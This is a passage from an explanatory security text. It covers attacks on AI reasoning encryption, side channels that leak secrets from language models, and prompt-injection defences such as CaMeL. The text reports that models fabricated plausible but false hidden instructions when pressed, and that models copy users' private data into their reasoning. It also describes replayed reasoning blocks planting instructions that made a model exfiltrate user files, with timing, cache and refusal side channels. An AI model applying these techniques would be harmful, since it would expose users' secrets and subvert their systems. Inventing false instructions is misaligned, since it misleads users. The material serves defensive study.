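Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such sessions from two public websites, GitHub and Hugging Face, and recovered the text of 315,320 blocks. They then had a language model label anything that looked like private information. It labeled at least one item in 1,028 blocks (0.3%). The share of affected sessions was much higher because the average session had 47 blocks. The reasoning leaked at least one sensitive item in 328 sessions (4.9%).

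Some of the sessions came from benchmarks that give an agent an invented person's name, passport and payment card to work with, and leaking those hurts nobody. Panfilov and colleagues therefore also counted the sessions of genuine users separately. These yielded 704 distinct items, which included:

- 62 API keys, which let a program use a paid or private service
- 33 passwords
- 24 access tokens
- 7 private encryption keys
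- 30 personal email addresses
- 130 names and 36 postal addresses

With the benchmarks included, the total rises to 912. The figures in the paper's abstract, 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, also come from the larger set, so they overstate the harm to real people. But the researchers point out that publicly shared sessions are probably cleaner than those companies keep private. A language model did the labelling, and may have missed some items and wrongly flagged others.

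The scan also gives some evidence that the models reproduced the reasoning accurately. All but 64 of the 704 items appeared in the visible part of the session they came from as well, and a model working from the block alone could hardly have guessed a matching password or key.

The 64 items are more troubling because nobody who read the visible session could have noticed them. Panfilov and colleagues suggest two explanations. The agent may have drawn the item from its memory of earlier conversations, or the user may have deleted it from the visible text before publishing. A third possibility is that the disclosing model got some of the items wrong, since the visible text cannot confirm them.

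People who replaced the passwords and names they found in a session before publishing it could still leak secrets, because neither a person nor a program can search text that only the provider can decrypt. Asking the agent to anonymize the session could increase the risk. The model often listed in its hidden reasoning the values it had to remove, so the visible text was clean but the new encrypted block contained the secrets.

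The author could only delete the blocks altogether, which Panfilov and colleagues recommend for any session in which an agent had access to private information. Anyone who later continues such a session won't have the model's earlier reasoning. Deleting the blocks from a session already online is too late if someone has copied it, and the researchers advise treating whatever was in the reasoning as exposed, which means replacing any passwords and keys it contained.

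The scan decrypted strangers' data without their consent. Panfilov and colleagues worked in an isolated environment, deleted the secrets after counting them, and shared their preliminary findings with the websites and providers before publication. A smaller sample would also have proved the flaw, but it would not have shown how common the leaks were.

### Planted instructions

The same gaps also allowed attackers to plant instructions in other people's sessions. Suppose an attacker gets a model to reason about a hostile instruction and puts the resulting encrypted block in a session that they share publicly. Someone else downloads and continues the session, perhaps to avoid paying to repeat hours of work. The provider's servers decrypt the block, and the model treats the instruction as part of its own earlier reasoning.

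This is an integrity failure, even though the attacker has not altered any bytes. The authentication tag proves that the provider's service produced the block, but not that the block belongs in this conversation. The signed approvals in the four-agent experiment had a similar weakness.

Panfilov and colleagues demonstrated that such an instruction could make a model send a user's files to an outside server, once during a small unrelated task and once in a long research session that the user had resumed. The attack would be hard to notice because the hostile text was inside a ciphertext that neither the user nor the user's filters could read. These demonstrations do not show how often the attack would succeed.

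Green had anticipated part of this in May. He warned that if an application passes users' messages on to a model, an outsider might slip a reasoning block into the conversation, and he advised developers to check what they forward.

### Disclosure

Before they published, Panfilov and colleagues informed the three providers, Microsoft and Hugging Face. Every provider acknowledged the report this time, and the researchers state that their main results were no longer reproducible by August 2026. However, in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) obtained full reasoning from two providers' models through a variant of the attack that the third provider had already blocked. They disclosed this variant too.

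On 11 August, Green added a note to his post saying that others had turned his idea into "a real working attack". The providers had at first doubted that the replays mattered, but about three months later they were blocking them. The cryptographic flaw had not changed in that time, but someone had demonstrated the damage.

### The repairs and their costs

Panfilov and colleagues proposed several repairs, and providers have adopted some of them. Most take away a freedom that honest customers were using.

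| Repair | What it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tie each block to an account | A stranger using a block from someone else's session | Work moved to an unrelated account loses its reasoning |
| Tie each block to the conversation before it | Moving a block into a new or edited conversation | Software that shortens or edits conversations has to change |
| Limit which models can read a block | A less guarded model disclosing a stronger one's reasoning | A switch to a cheaper model loses the reasoning |
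| Store reasoning on the provider's servers | Customers and thieves holding the ciphertext | Storage, and conflict with promises to keep no data |
| Delete reasoning after each turn | Disclosure in any later turn | The model cannot build on its earlier reasoning |
| Retire the old keys | Decryption of blocks already published | Customers cannot resume old sessions with their reasoning |

The first two are forms of context binding. The provider can tie a block to an account by including the account's identifier in the associated data, as the clinic could have done with the patient's number. This needs no storage, and Panfilov and colleagues call it the simplest and cheapest repair. It protects customers from strangers, but it doesn't stop customers from extracting the reasoning in their own blocks.

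Tying a block to its conversation is harder, because customers have good reasons to change conversations. Their software replaces old messages with a summary when a session grows too long, or starts two new lines of work from the same point. If each block depended on every earlier word, any such change would make it useless. Panfilov and colleagues therefore suggest a chain in which each block depends only on the account, the session and the block before it. In slightly simplified notation, the associated data of block n + 1 are

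aₙ₊₁ = H(user ∥ session ∥ H(rₙ ∥ salt₂) ∥ salt₁).

Here rₙ is the reasoning in block n, and ∥ joins two pieces of text. H is a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. The salts are extra values that make the fingerprints harder to guess. A block taken out of its session fails the check because the block before it is missing. The chain doesn't stop someone who copies an entire conversation in its original order, so its inventors claim only that theft takes more effort and is easier to trace.

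Anthropic chose a stricter rule for its newer models. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a block works only if the operator's instructions, the tools and all the earlier messages are the same as when the model produced it. If anything has changed, the customer gets an error or can choose to have the model continue without the block. Anthropic warns that removing blocks can make the model produce considerably more text, which the customer pays for. Developers whose software rewrites earlier messages have to adapt it, and Anthropic has built its own features for shortening conversations and changing tools partway through. Leaving conversations unaltered saves some money because the service can reuse more of its work from earlier requests.

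Anthropic is still phasing in the context-binding rule. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, it applies to all accounts. On four slightly older models it applies only to accounts opened since 31 August, because Anthropic saw the most abuse among new accounts. A separate rule, which also covers only some models, ties blocks to the account that created them or to linked accounts in the same organisation. Snyk simplifies this in its summary, stating that a block works only in its own conversation and with its own model.

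The separation between models is also a matter of degree. According to Anthropic's documentation from November, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can read each other's blocks and those of several less capable models, but no other model can read theirs. Customers can usually keep the reasoning when they switch to a stronger model, but they lose it when they switch to a weaker one. This also affects customers who did not choose to switch, since a safety filter can divert a request to another model, which then has to continue from the visible conversation alone.

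Server-side storage looks like the most thorough fix because the ciphertext never leaves the provider and the customer receives only a random identifier. It would rule out replay altogether, as Panfilov and colleagues write, only if the server also checks who presents the identifier. A random identifier that anyone may use is a capability in Hardy's sense, and an author who published one in a session record would give every reader the right to use it. Server-side storage therefore adds to account binding but cannot replace it.

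The conflict with zero data retention also applies less widely than it did. Anthropic's *Release notes* state that using Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 requires 30-day data retention unless the company has expressly agreed otherwise. Storing the reasoning for a few weeks would therefore not break a promise to most customers of those models.

None of the binding schemes can protect blocks that people published before the change, because those blocks do not record whose they were. The provider therefore has to retire the old keys and refuse everything encrypted under them. To spare companies with large archives, Panfilov and colleagues suggest a transition period in which customers who can prove that a session is theirs may have its blocks re-encrypted under the new scheme.

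### A model has to read what it continues

Authenticated encryption could end the padding oracle, but it cannot stop a model from acting as a decryption oracle. The provider decrypts a reasoning block so that its content will influence the model's next output, which the customer reads. Even with perfect context binding, customers can return to their own conversation and try to get the original model to reveal its reasoning.

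Panfilov and colleagues conclude that encrypted reasoning is at best "semi-hidden" unless the model resists every attempt to extract it. Providers can train models to refuse, and Anthropic's newer models may decline requests to put their reasoning into the answer. But this defense, like those against prompt injection, does not work every time.

Once context binding makes a block work only in its owner's account, only the people whose session it came from can attack it, and most of the private data in it will be theirs or their own customers'. Binding can therefore largely prevent strangers from reading the encrypted reasoning in published sessions, but it cannot hide the reasoning from the provider's own customers, because the provider has to let the model read it while those customers are asking the questions.

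### Should providers encrypt reasoning at all?

The dispute is over whether that second aim justifies the drawbacks for users. Anthropic defends it by arguing that distillation happens on an industrial scale, through thousands of fake accounts, and that the copied models gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development. The company also has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models, but that doesn't make the safety argument wrong.

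Outsiders can hardly tell how much hidden reasoning has been copied. Panfilov and colleagues looked for traces of copying by giving Kimi K3, an open model, the first 1% of the reasoning they had recovered from a Claude model. Kimi's visible answers moved closer to Claude's wording on 29 of 30 problems, while Inkling, another open model, showed no comparable change. The result is suggestive, but the researchers say it cannot establish that distillation occurred.

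There is also some evidence that hiding the full reasoning does not prevent distillation. Javaheri and colleagues had a weak model expand the summaries that providers do show into approximate reasoning, then trained a small model on the result. After further training that rewarded correct answers, the small model performed about as well as one trained on the full hidden reasoning. They tested only small models on mathematics, so the finding may not apply to a competitor building a large one. If it does, a determined competitor does not need the text that providers withhold from their customers.

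The concealment hurts customers, who can't check a session for private data before sharing it or see a planted instruction. They have to rely on the summaries, which are not always accurate. On one competition problem, the summary described an orderly calculation, but the recovered reasoning showed that the model began by recognizing the problem and stating the correct answer. Panfilov and colleagues found many such mismatches while reading, but did not measure how common they are.

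They see arguments for and against publishing a model's reasoning. Hidden reasoning lets a model consider dangerous material without passing it on, and publishing it would remove that protection. But for monitoring alone, they would prefer users to see the full text, because many more people could then notice when a model reasons in worrying ways. A provider cannot easily show the reasoning to customers and hide it from competitors, since a competitor can open an account.

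One compromise they raise is to stop encrypting the reasoning of older models, since competitors have less to gain from it. This would give researchers real reasoning to study, but customers using current models would still have to delete the encrypted blocks before sharing a session.

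## Can a model reveal a secret without stating it?

The attacks on encrypted reasoning worked because a model wrote out the hidden text. A model that never does this can still reveal a secret if something else about its response varies with the secret. For example, the server in a padding oracle attack never prints the plaintext but reacts differently to valid and invalid padding. With a language model, the difference may be a refusal, a longer wait or a larger encrypted packet.

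Zhang and colleagues trace software side channels to a single root cause, which is that a program's behavior while it runs depends on the secret. Programmers can often remove this dependence from a cipher by rewriting it to take the same steps whatever the key is. That is much harder with a language model, because its output is supposed to depend on its whole input.

### How much one response can reveal

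If an attacker can distinguish k different responses to a query, one response reveals at most log₂(k) bits about the secret. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The limit is 1 bit if the attacker can only tell a refusal from a reply, and 2 bits if the attacker can distinguish four responses.

*Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) proves this in two steps. Write S for the secret, O for the response the attacker observes, I(S; O) for the information that O gives about S, and H(O) for the uncertainty about O beforehand. A response can't reveal more than there was to learn from it, so I(S; O) is at most H(O). The uncertainty about k possible responses is greatest when they are all equally likely, and it is then log₂(k). So

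I(S; O) ≤ H(O) ≤ log₂(k).

The actual leak can be far smaller. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) gives the example of a program that checks guesses against a random 64-bit password. The program has two possible responses, so it can leak at most 1 bit per guess, but a guess is almost certain to be wrong and reveals only about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits on average. Vaudenay's padding oracle attack needs an average of 2,048 queries to decrypt a 128-bit block, so each query reveals a sixteenth of a bit on average.

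Noise lowers the rate further. If an attacker misreads a yes-or-no signal with probability p, in either direction, each reading carries at most

1 + p log₂(p) + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 0.53 bits when one reading in ten is wrong, 0.03 bits when four in ten are wrong, and nothing when the attacker might as well toss a coin. Until that point, the attacker can make up for the noise by repeating the query.

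Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, turn the rate into a minimum number of queries. If the secret has K equally likely values, each response leaks I bits, and the attacker accepts a probability ε of getting the secret wrong, the attacker needs at least

((1 − ε) log₂(K) − 1) / I

queries. For a 128-bit key, a 10% chance of error and a leak of 0.1 bits per response, that is about 1,140 queries. A defense that halves the leak doubles the minimum. Kaneko and Baldwin also give a shorter formula, log₂(1/ε) / I, but it fails for very short secrets, because a noiseless signal can reveal a one-bit secret in one query however small ε is.

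The experiments tested attacks on seven models, including attempts to extract hidden instructions. When attackers adapted their queries to earlier responses, the number of queries they needed was roughly inversely proportional to the size of the leak. Attackers who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries, while those who also saw the model's reasoning needed a few dozen.

### The amount of hidden reasoning

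Matthew Green tested a signal of this kind in the same weekend project where he replayed encrypted blocks, described in *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning*. He gave a model a secret and strict instructions not to disclose it. The visible answers were the same whatever the secret was, but the amount of hidden reasoning varied with the secret. Green recovered a one-byte secret in 80 trials, using ten for each bit.

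He sorted the responses by whether their reasoning was short or long, so each trial could reveal at most 1 bit. His rate was 0.1 bits per trial, partly because he chose to run ten trials for each bit. He gives no error rate, and an attacker with a clear signal could use fewer trials. At his rate, a random 128-bit key would take 1,280 trials, which is slow for a person but easy for a program.

The amount of reasoning affects the size of the encrypted block, the number of reasoning tokens the provider reports, and the model's response time. Green got a very similar signal from response time alone, which anyone with a chat window can measure without receiving the encrypted block.

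The experiment recovered a secret that Green had planted himself. He also hoped to extract the providers' own hidden instructions, but found that the GPT and Claude models have none when developers use them through the programming interface. The models still answered that they had such instructions and, when pressed, generated plausible but false ones. An attacker who can't check the result may therefore mistake a made-up secret for a real one.

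Green thinks better encryption would not stop this leak. Encryption hides the content of the reasoning, but the model still reasons at greater length for one value of the secret than for another. Context binding doesn't help either, because it restricts where a block is valid and the attacker never needs to move one. A provider could pad every block to the same length, but it bills customers by the token, so they would still see the count.

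Green suggests that a model could apply a policy check before it reasons about a secret, but he notes that such a check often requires reasoning too. He reported both the side channel and the replays to OpenAI and Anthropic, but his post mentions no fix for the side channel.

### Reasoning that repeats private data

Models also tend to copy private data into their reasoning when they don't need to. Tommaso Green, Gubri and colleagues measured this in *Leaky Thoughts* (2025), using open models, whose full reasoning anyone can read. They wrote profiles of 20 invented people, each with 26 details such as age and health conditions. They then asked the model whether to share each detail in eight situations, such as booking a restaurant table, for a total of 4,160 prompts.

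Researchers told eight reasoning models to use placeholders in their reasoning instead of the real details. Seven of the models used a placeholder in about 1% of cases or fewer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 5%. Between 19% and 78% of the reasoning texts contained at least one real detail, depending on the model. In a sample the researchers read themselves, about three-quarters of these leaks were simple recall, such as stating a person's age because the question was about age.

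This matters even if nobody else is supposed to see the reasoning, because the models sometimes continued reasoning in the answer. This happened in 5.55% of outputs on average and in 26.4% for the worst model. When Green and colleagues made three models reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, private details appeared about 10 percentage points less often in the answers but about 12 points more often in the reasoning.

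Replacing the private details with placeholders before the model wrote its answer improved privacy by about 3 points on average, but it made the models about 8 points worse at sharing the details they were supposed to share. The models evidently relied on the private details to some extent in their reasoning.

Newer models have the same weakness. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) tested four families of models with confidential records about third parties. Protected information appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in 3% to 49% of replies, depending on the model. Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely disclosed anything in its answers, but half its replies exposed protected records when the reasoning was included. An instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning made no significant difference for any model.

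### A secret that shapes ordinary answers

A model's final answer can also leak information about a secret it never mentions. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight proprietary models a random number to keep private. All eight refused every direct request for it. The researchers then gave them harmless tasks and trained small models to guess the number from the outputs.

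Guesses of two-digit numbers were always right for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Guesses of four-digit numbers were exactly right 82% of the time for Opus and 44% for Gemini, against a chance rate of one in ten thousand. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast revealed nothing measurable about numbers of four digits or more.

Fairoze and colleagues explain the leak by what they call suppression. A model that must not reveal a number also avoids it where it would otherwise have turned up by chance. An observer who sees enough of the model's output can notice the gap, much as a colleague who never mentions one particular client eventually draws attention to that client. The researchers measure suppression as

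1 − (how often the model writes the secret) / (how often it would by chance),

so a model that never writes the number scores 1 and a model that ignores the instruction scores 0. When they placed several numbers in the input and protected only one, they could recover only the protected number.

If this explanation is right, firmer instructions should make the model reveal more of the secret, and on Opus 4.6 they did. Guesses were no better than chance when the model had a one-line instruction, but 64% of the digits were correct when it had a long, emphatic confidentiality policy. On Gemini 3.1 Pro the wording made little difference, because the model avoided the number almost completely with every version.

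The percentages are best cases for the attacker, because the researchers report the most revealing task and the best guessing method for each model. The attacker also has to know how long the secret is. Tasks that involved writing numbers leaked most and open-ended ones leaked almost nothing, so the result is more worrying for a PIN than for a medical history. However, a related test on one invented user's stored memories also found a signal, though a weaker one. When both methods were allowed the same small share of false alarms, a classifier trained on Opus's answers detected 14% of the memories that were present, compared with 8% for a method that looked only for explicit mentions.

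The models tested date from early 2026 or earlier, and the paper reports no fix. It describes the leak as a by-product of following instructions well that no single patch would remove.

Refusals can depend on the secret as well. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) compared three models' responses to requests that did and did not touch on a hidden string. MiMo v2.6 Pro and DeepSeek v4.1 Flash refused in a pattern that depended on the string, while Gemini 3.8 Flash did not. The test was small, but it shows how a refusal meant to protect a secret can confirm a guess about it.

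### Filters that reveal what they block

A filter outside the model can have the same effect. Some products block answers that repeat the model's training data word for word, partly to protect privacy. But this lets a user learn whether a passage was in the training data, because a passage that the filter blocks probably was and one that gets through was not.

Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, tested how much an attacker could learn from a filter on GPT-Neo, a family of small open models. Their filter blocked every 20-token sequence in the models' training data, and they added 1,000 private encryption keys to its list. The models had never seen these keys, so only the filter could reveal them.

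The researchers recovered about 90% of the keys. They assumed the attacker knew the standard opening line of a key file. The filter's reactions then showed whether a guess at the next few characters was right, so they could extend the key piece by piece, as the padding oracle attack does byte by byte. This took about 340,000 queries per key for the two larger models. Each query leaked only about a hundredth of a bit, but the service did not limit the number of queries.

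This was a simulation, so no vendor had anything to fix. Debenedetti and colleagues also examined a real filter used in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. They checked which changes to a popular public program the filter treated as training data, and inferred that GitHub had last collected its data in October 2021. That data was public, so the test exposed no private information. The researchers report no change to the filter.

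### Caches shared between customers

A model has to process the whole input before it can write its first word. Providers cache some of this work and reuse it when a later request begins with the same text, which makes the response faster. If all customers share one cache, a customer who gets an unusually fast response can infer that somebody else has recently sent a text with the same opening.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, looked for such caches at 17 providers in September and October 2024. They used long prompts of random letters, which nobody else could have sent. They sent a prompt from one account, then timed a prompt with the same opening from another. They compared 250 such timings with 250 for entirely new prompts, and counted a difference only if chance alone would produce it less than once in 100 million times.

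They found caching at eight providers. Seven of these, including OpenAI and Microsoft Azure, shared a cache between unrelated customers for at least one model. Anthropic shared its cache only within a customer's own organisation, as its documentation stated, and OpenAI did the same for its chat model GPT-4o mini. The leak at OpenAI affected a model that turns text into numbers for search.

Gu and colleagues could confirm a guess about a long text but could not extract an unknown one word by word. One more matching token changed the response time too little to detect reliably. Repeating the measurement didn't help much, because the first attempt put the attacker's own prompt into the cache.

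The researchers informed the providers in October 2024 and waited more than 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending the sharing between organisations or documenting their policy. OpenAI closed its leak before the paper came out.

Researchers have since gone further in tests on their own servers. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, tested their defense against three published attacks that reconstruct another user's text from cache timings. *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG* (2026) found a similar leak in newer caches, which can reuse text from the middle of a prompt, and presented a defense that evened out response times.

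### The shape of encrypted traffic

An eavesdropper on the network can learn something about a model's answer without sending any queries. Most chat services send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it. TLS encrypts each piece but adds only a fixed amount to its length. Someone who runs a Wi-Fi network or works for an internet provider can therefore see the sizes and timing of the pieces, which depend on the answer.

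In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether this sequence reveals the topic of a conversation. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions, recorded the encrypted traffic, and trained classifiers to pick out the money laundering questions. The classifiers had to recognize versions of the question they had not seen in training.

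The classifiers' scores are on a scale where 100% is perfect and random guessing gets about 50%. The paper's text reports scores above 98% for 17 of the 28 models, but its detailed results show 13 at 98% or more and 17 above 97%. The lowest score was 71%, for Amazon's Nova Lite. For most models, the classifiers worked well using only the sizes.

McDonald and Bar Or project that, for 17 models, an eavesdropper could find at least a fifth of the conversations about the topic without any false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 were about it. The data do not really support so exact a projection. For several models, the projected share of correct alarms drops from 100% to 10.5% when the eavesdropper tries to find half of the conversations. A single false alarm among about 2,300 ordinary questions would produce this drop, which suggests that the test contained roughly that many. Even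 if a test of that size produced no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as 13 in every 10,000 ordinary conversations, at the 95% confidence level. McDonald and Bar Or advise interpreting the projections conservatively. The classifiers clearly detect the topic, but it is uncertain how useful they would be for monitoring a whole population.

The researchers tried three defenses on GPT-4o mini, a model that proved unusually hard to protect.

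| Defense | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Add random text to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Insert dummy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Sending tokens in batches worked much better for most of the other models tested. Dummy packets didn't slow the answers but doubled or tripled the traffic.

McDonald and Bar Or began informing the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI addressed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act or never replied. According to Microsoft's blog post *Whisper Leak* (2025), OpenAI now adds a field of random text of varying length to each piece of an answer, Azure copied this, and Mistral did something similar.

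Microsoft considers the remaining risk on Azure no longer practical. A score of 92.9% after the fix is compatible with that view because, when the topic is rare, false alarms far outnumber correct ones even at a low false-alarm rate. Before the fix, a different set of recordings from the same Azure model scored 93.4%. At that level, the projection was that only 2.3% of alarms would be correct if the eavesdropper wanted to find a tenth of the conversations on the topic. But the scores rose when the researchers collected more data, so a patient eavesdropper might do better.

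### Removing the signal or blurring it

Some defenses make the observable behavior independent of the secret. Others only make the dependence harder to measure, which slows attackers but doesn't stop those who can keep collecting observations.

| Defense | Effect on the signal | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the secret out of the model's input | Removes it | The model cannot do work that requires the secret |
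| Give each user a separate cache | Removes it between users | Slower responses and more computing |
| Delay cached responses to match uncached ones | Removes it if the match is exact | Users lose the faster responses |
| Send pieces of fixed size at a fixed rate | Removes it, apart from the total length | Delay and extra traffic |
| Add random padding, batches or dummy packets | Blurs it | Repeated observation averages out the noise |
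| Limit the number of queries | Leaves it, but caps the total leak | Short secrets and passive eavesdroppers |

Keeping the secret out of the input is the most reliable protection for passwords and access keys. A model rarely needs to read a key, because the surrounding software can add it to a tool call after the model has written the call. Neither the answer nor the amount of reasoning can then depend on the key. This doesn't work for an assistant that has to discuss a patient's diagnosis with the patient's doctor. Fairoze and colleagues suggest training models so that their output doesn't vary with a protected value, but they see a way to do this only when the possible values form a small, known set, such as four-digit numbers.

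Separate caches fully prevent one customer from spying on another through the cache, and Gu and colleagues expected them to slow responses only slightly, since different users seldom send long texts with the same opening. But on Yan and Zhang's test server, separation raised the typical wait for the first word by about 45% for a mid-sized model, and several-fold for smaller models under heavy load. The difference probably depends on what people send, because many applications put the same long instructions before every user's question. In that case, a cache for each organisation would keep most of the benefit of caching, but it wouldn't protect an application's users from one another, since the operator usually sends all their requests through one account.

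Yan and Zhang propose a compromise called Mirage, which lets everyone share a cache but counts how many different continuations people have tried after each sensitive opening. Once the count passes a limit, Mirage delays the responses so that they look uncached, while the server continues to work at full speed. In their tests, this made all three attacks little better than guessing. Mirage leaves the first few queries unprotected because a long secret takes many queries to extract. This doesn't protect a secret with only two possible values, such as whether a patient tested positive, because the first query may reveal it. Mirage also doesn't hide how many tokens a model produces, so it would not have stopped Green.

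Random padding adds noise to an attacker's measurements. Averaging n independent measurements reduces that noise by a factor of √n, so if the noise doubles, the attacker needs four times as many measurements. Padding therefore works well against someone who sees each conversation once, as an eavesdropper usually does, but poorly against someone who can repeat the same question many times.

A limit on queries addresses that second attacker. At Green's rate of 0.1 bits per trial, 100 trials reveal about 10 bits, which is harmless for a 128-bit key but is most of the 13.3 bits in a four-digit PIN. Attackers can also open more accounts, so a provider may want to compare queries across accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a published defense that does this by rejecting any query that closely resembles an earlier one from any user. They submitted 1,000 images as other users' queries and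 then tried to tell these apart from 1,000 new ones. They succeeded every time, because the defense rejected exactly the images that somebody had already sent.

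## Can a system stay safe when its model is confused?

David C cites a rule for limiting what a confused model can do, which came out of a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista on the social network X. When a model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to those of that party. After reading a stranger's email, for example, the model can do only what the stranger could have done without it.

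### Dropping to the sender's privileges

Suppose an assistant can read a user's mailbox and calendar, send mail and delete messages. The user asks for a summary of the morning's email, which includes a message from a stranger. The stranger is allowed to send text to the user, but not to read the calendar, write in the user's name or delete anything. Under the rule, the assistant loses these powers when it opens the message, and can then only show the user a summary. A hidden instruction to forward last month's mail would fail even if the model tried to obey it.

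The rule also forbids much of what people want from an assistant. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks the assistant to reply to an email with whatever information the sender requested. The assistant needs the sender's text, the user's mailbox and the power to send, and the rule never allows all three together. The assistant also couldn't pay a bill that arrived by email. If it reads messages from several people, it should keep only the privileges they all share, so one stranger's message in a batch of twenty removes nearly all its privileges.

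The software also has to remove the privileges at the right time. Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, studies a "fence": when the agent first reads outside text, the software revokes every tool that a hostile instruction could misuse. Dongol used the proof checker Isabelle to prove that the fence prevents leaks and unwanted actions in a mathematical model of an agent. The protection fails if the software locks the tools only after the agent has read an email and then a secret, because an instruction in the email can act before the lock. It also fails if the software returns the tools while the email is still in the model's input, but a fresh session without the email is safe.

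### A plan that outside text cannot change

The rule is so restrictive because one model both reads the email and chooses the next action. In 2023, Willison proposed dividing this work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. Outside text goes only to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results by name, such as "summary 1", and ordinary software fills in the content when it carries out a tool call.

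A stranger can then no longer choose the tools, but can still influence their inputs. Suppose a user wants to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, so anyone who can edit the notes may be able to make it return a different one. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich pointed out this flaw in 2025 and designed CaMeL to correct it. CaMeL labels each value with its origin and checks a policy before each tool call. Its name is short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", but these capabilities are labels on data, not the kind of references Hardy described.

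*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a harmless request in which the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The privileged model sees the request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the email, has the quarantined model find the address, and sends the reminder. The text of the reminder is already in the program.
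2. CaMeL's interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter accepts only text in the form of an email address, and labels it untrusted as well because it came from the email.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the policy, which allows mail only to trusted recipients. If the user's settings list Bob's address as trusted, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the interpreter asks the user.

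An instruction in the email to forward the whole mailbox would have no effect, because the program contains no such step. The email could still supply a false address. The user would then see a question about an unfamiliar recipient, but the same question appears when the address is genuine and Bob is a new contact.

In effect, CaMeL tracks provenance in agents as Rajani and colleagues did in ordinary programs. The interpreter can trace a value through a few lines of Python, whereas nobody can trace one through a language model's billions of numbers. The design may also improve privacy. Finding an address is easier than writing a plan, so a small quarantined model could run on the user's computer, and the privileged model's provider would never receive the email.

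### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (October 2026) tested CaMeL in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* One of the group, Ilia Shumailov, had helped design CaMeL. They adapted AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, travel and the chat service Slack, and 35 goals for an attacker who plants instructions in tool results. They divided the tools among several sub-agents under an orchestrator, then ran 949 attacks on each model in each arrangement. The table shows how many succeeded.

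| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL made the most difference to models that often obeyed the attacker. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, but AgentDojo uses a fixed set of attacks. Anthropic's tests with Shade showed how much a stronger attacker can change such a result. CaMeL's protection should depend far less on the attacker's skill, because the model that makes the plan does not read the attacker's text.

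The few attacks that got past CaMeL all crossed from one agent to another. In a demonstration of this failure, every agent was running CaMeL, but the system as a whole was still unsafe. A user asked the orchestrator to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A database agent returned records that contained a hostile instruction. The orchestrator handled the records as data, but then pasted the summary into its request to a notification agent, which treated the orchestrator as its user. The notification agent's privileged model therefore read the instruction and planned an extra email to the attacker.

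The researchers' fix is Multi-CaMeL, in which an orchestrator sends instructions through one channel and values from tools through another. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output, much as a parameterised query leaves a blank for outside text. The improvement over using CaMeL in each agent is about nine attacks in 4,745. That would be weak evidence by itself, but it is more convincing because the new rule blocks the route that all of those attacks took.

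Both designs made the agents less useful. On 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of professional work for an orchestrator and four sub-agents, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, but by only 0.85 for those two. This is partly because the privileged model has to write code for results it has not seen. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance before CaMeL performed reasonably well.

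These tests used CaMeL without any policies, so they measure only the effect of the fixed plan. Policies can reduce task completion much more. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completed.

CaMeL also takes longer because it uses two models and writes whole programs. *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than defenses based on prompts or filters. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, estimated that an assistant checking ten emails might take more than ten seconds, though they based this on the speed of an older model. They suggest reusing plans for common requests and reading structured data with ordinary code instead of a model.

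### What a fixed plan leaves open

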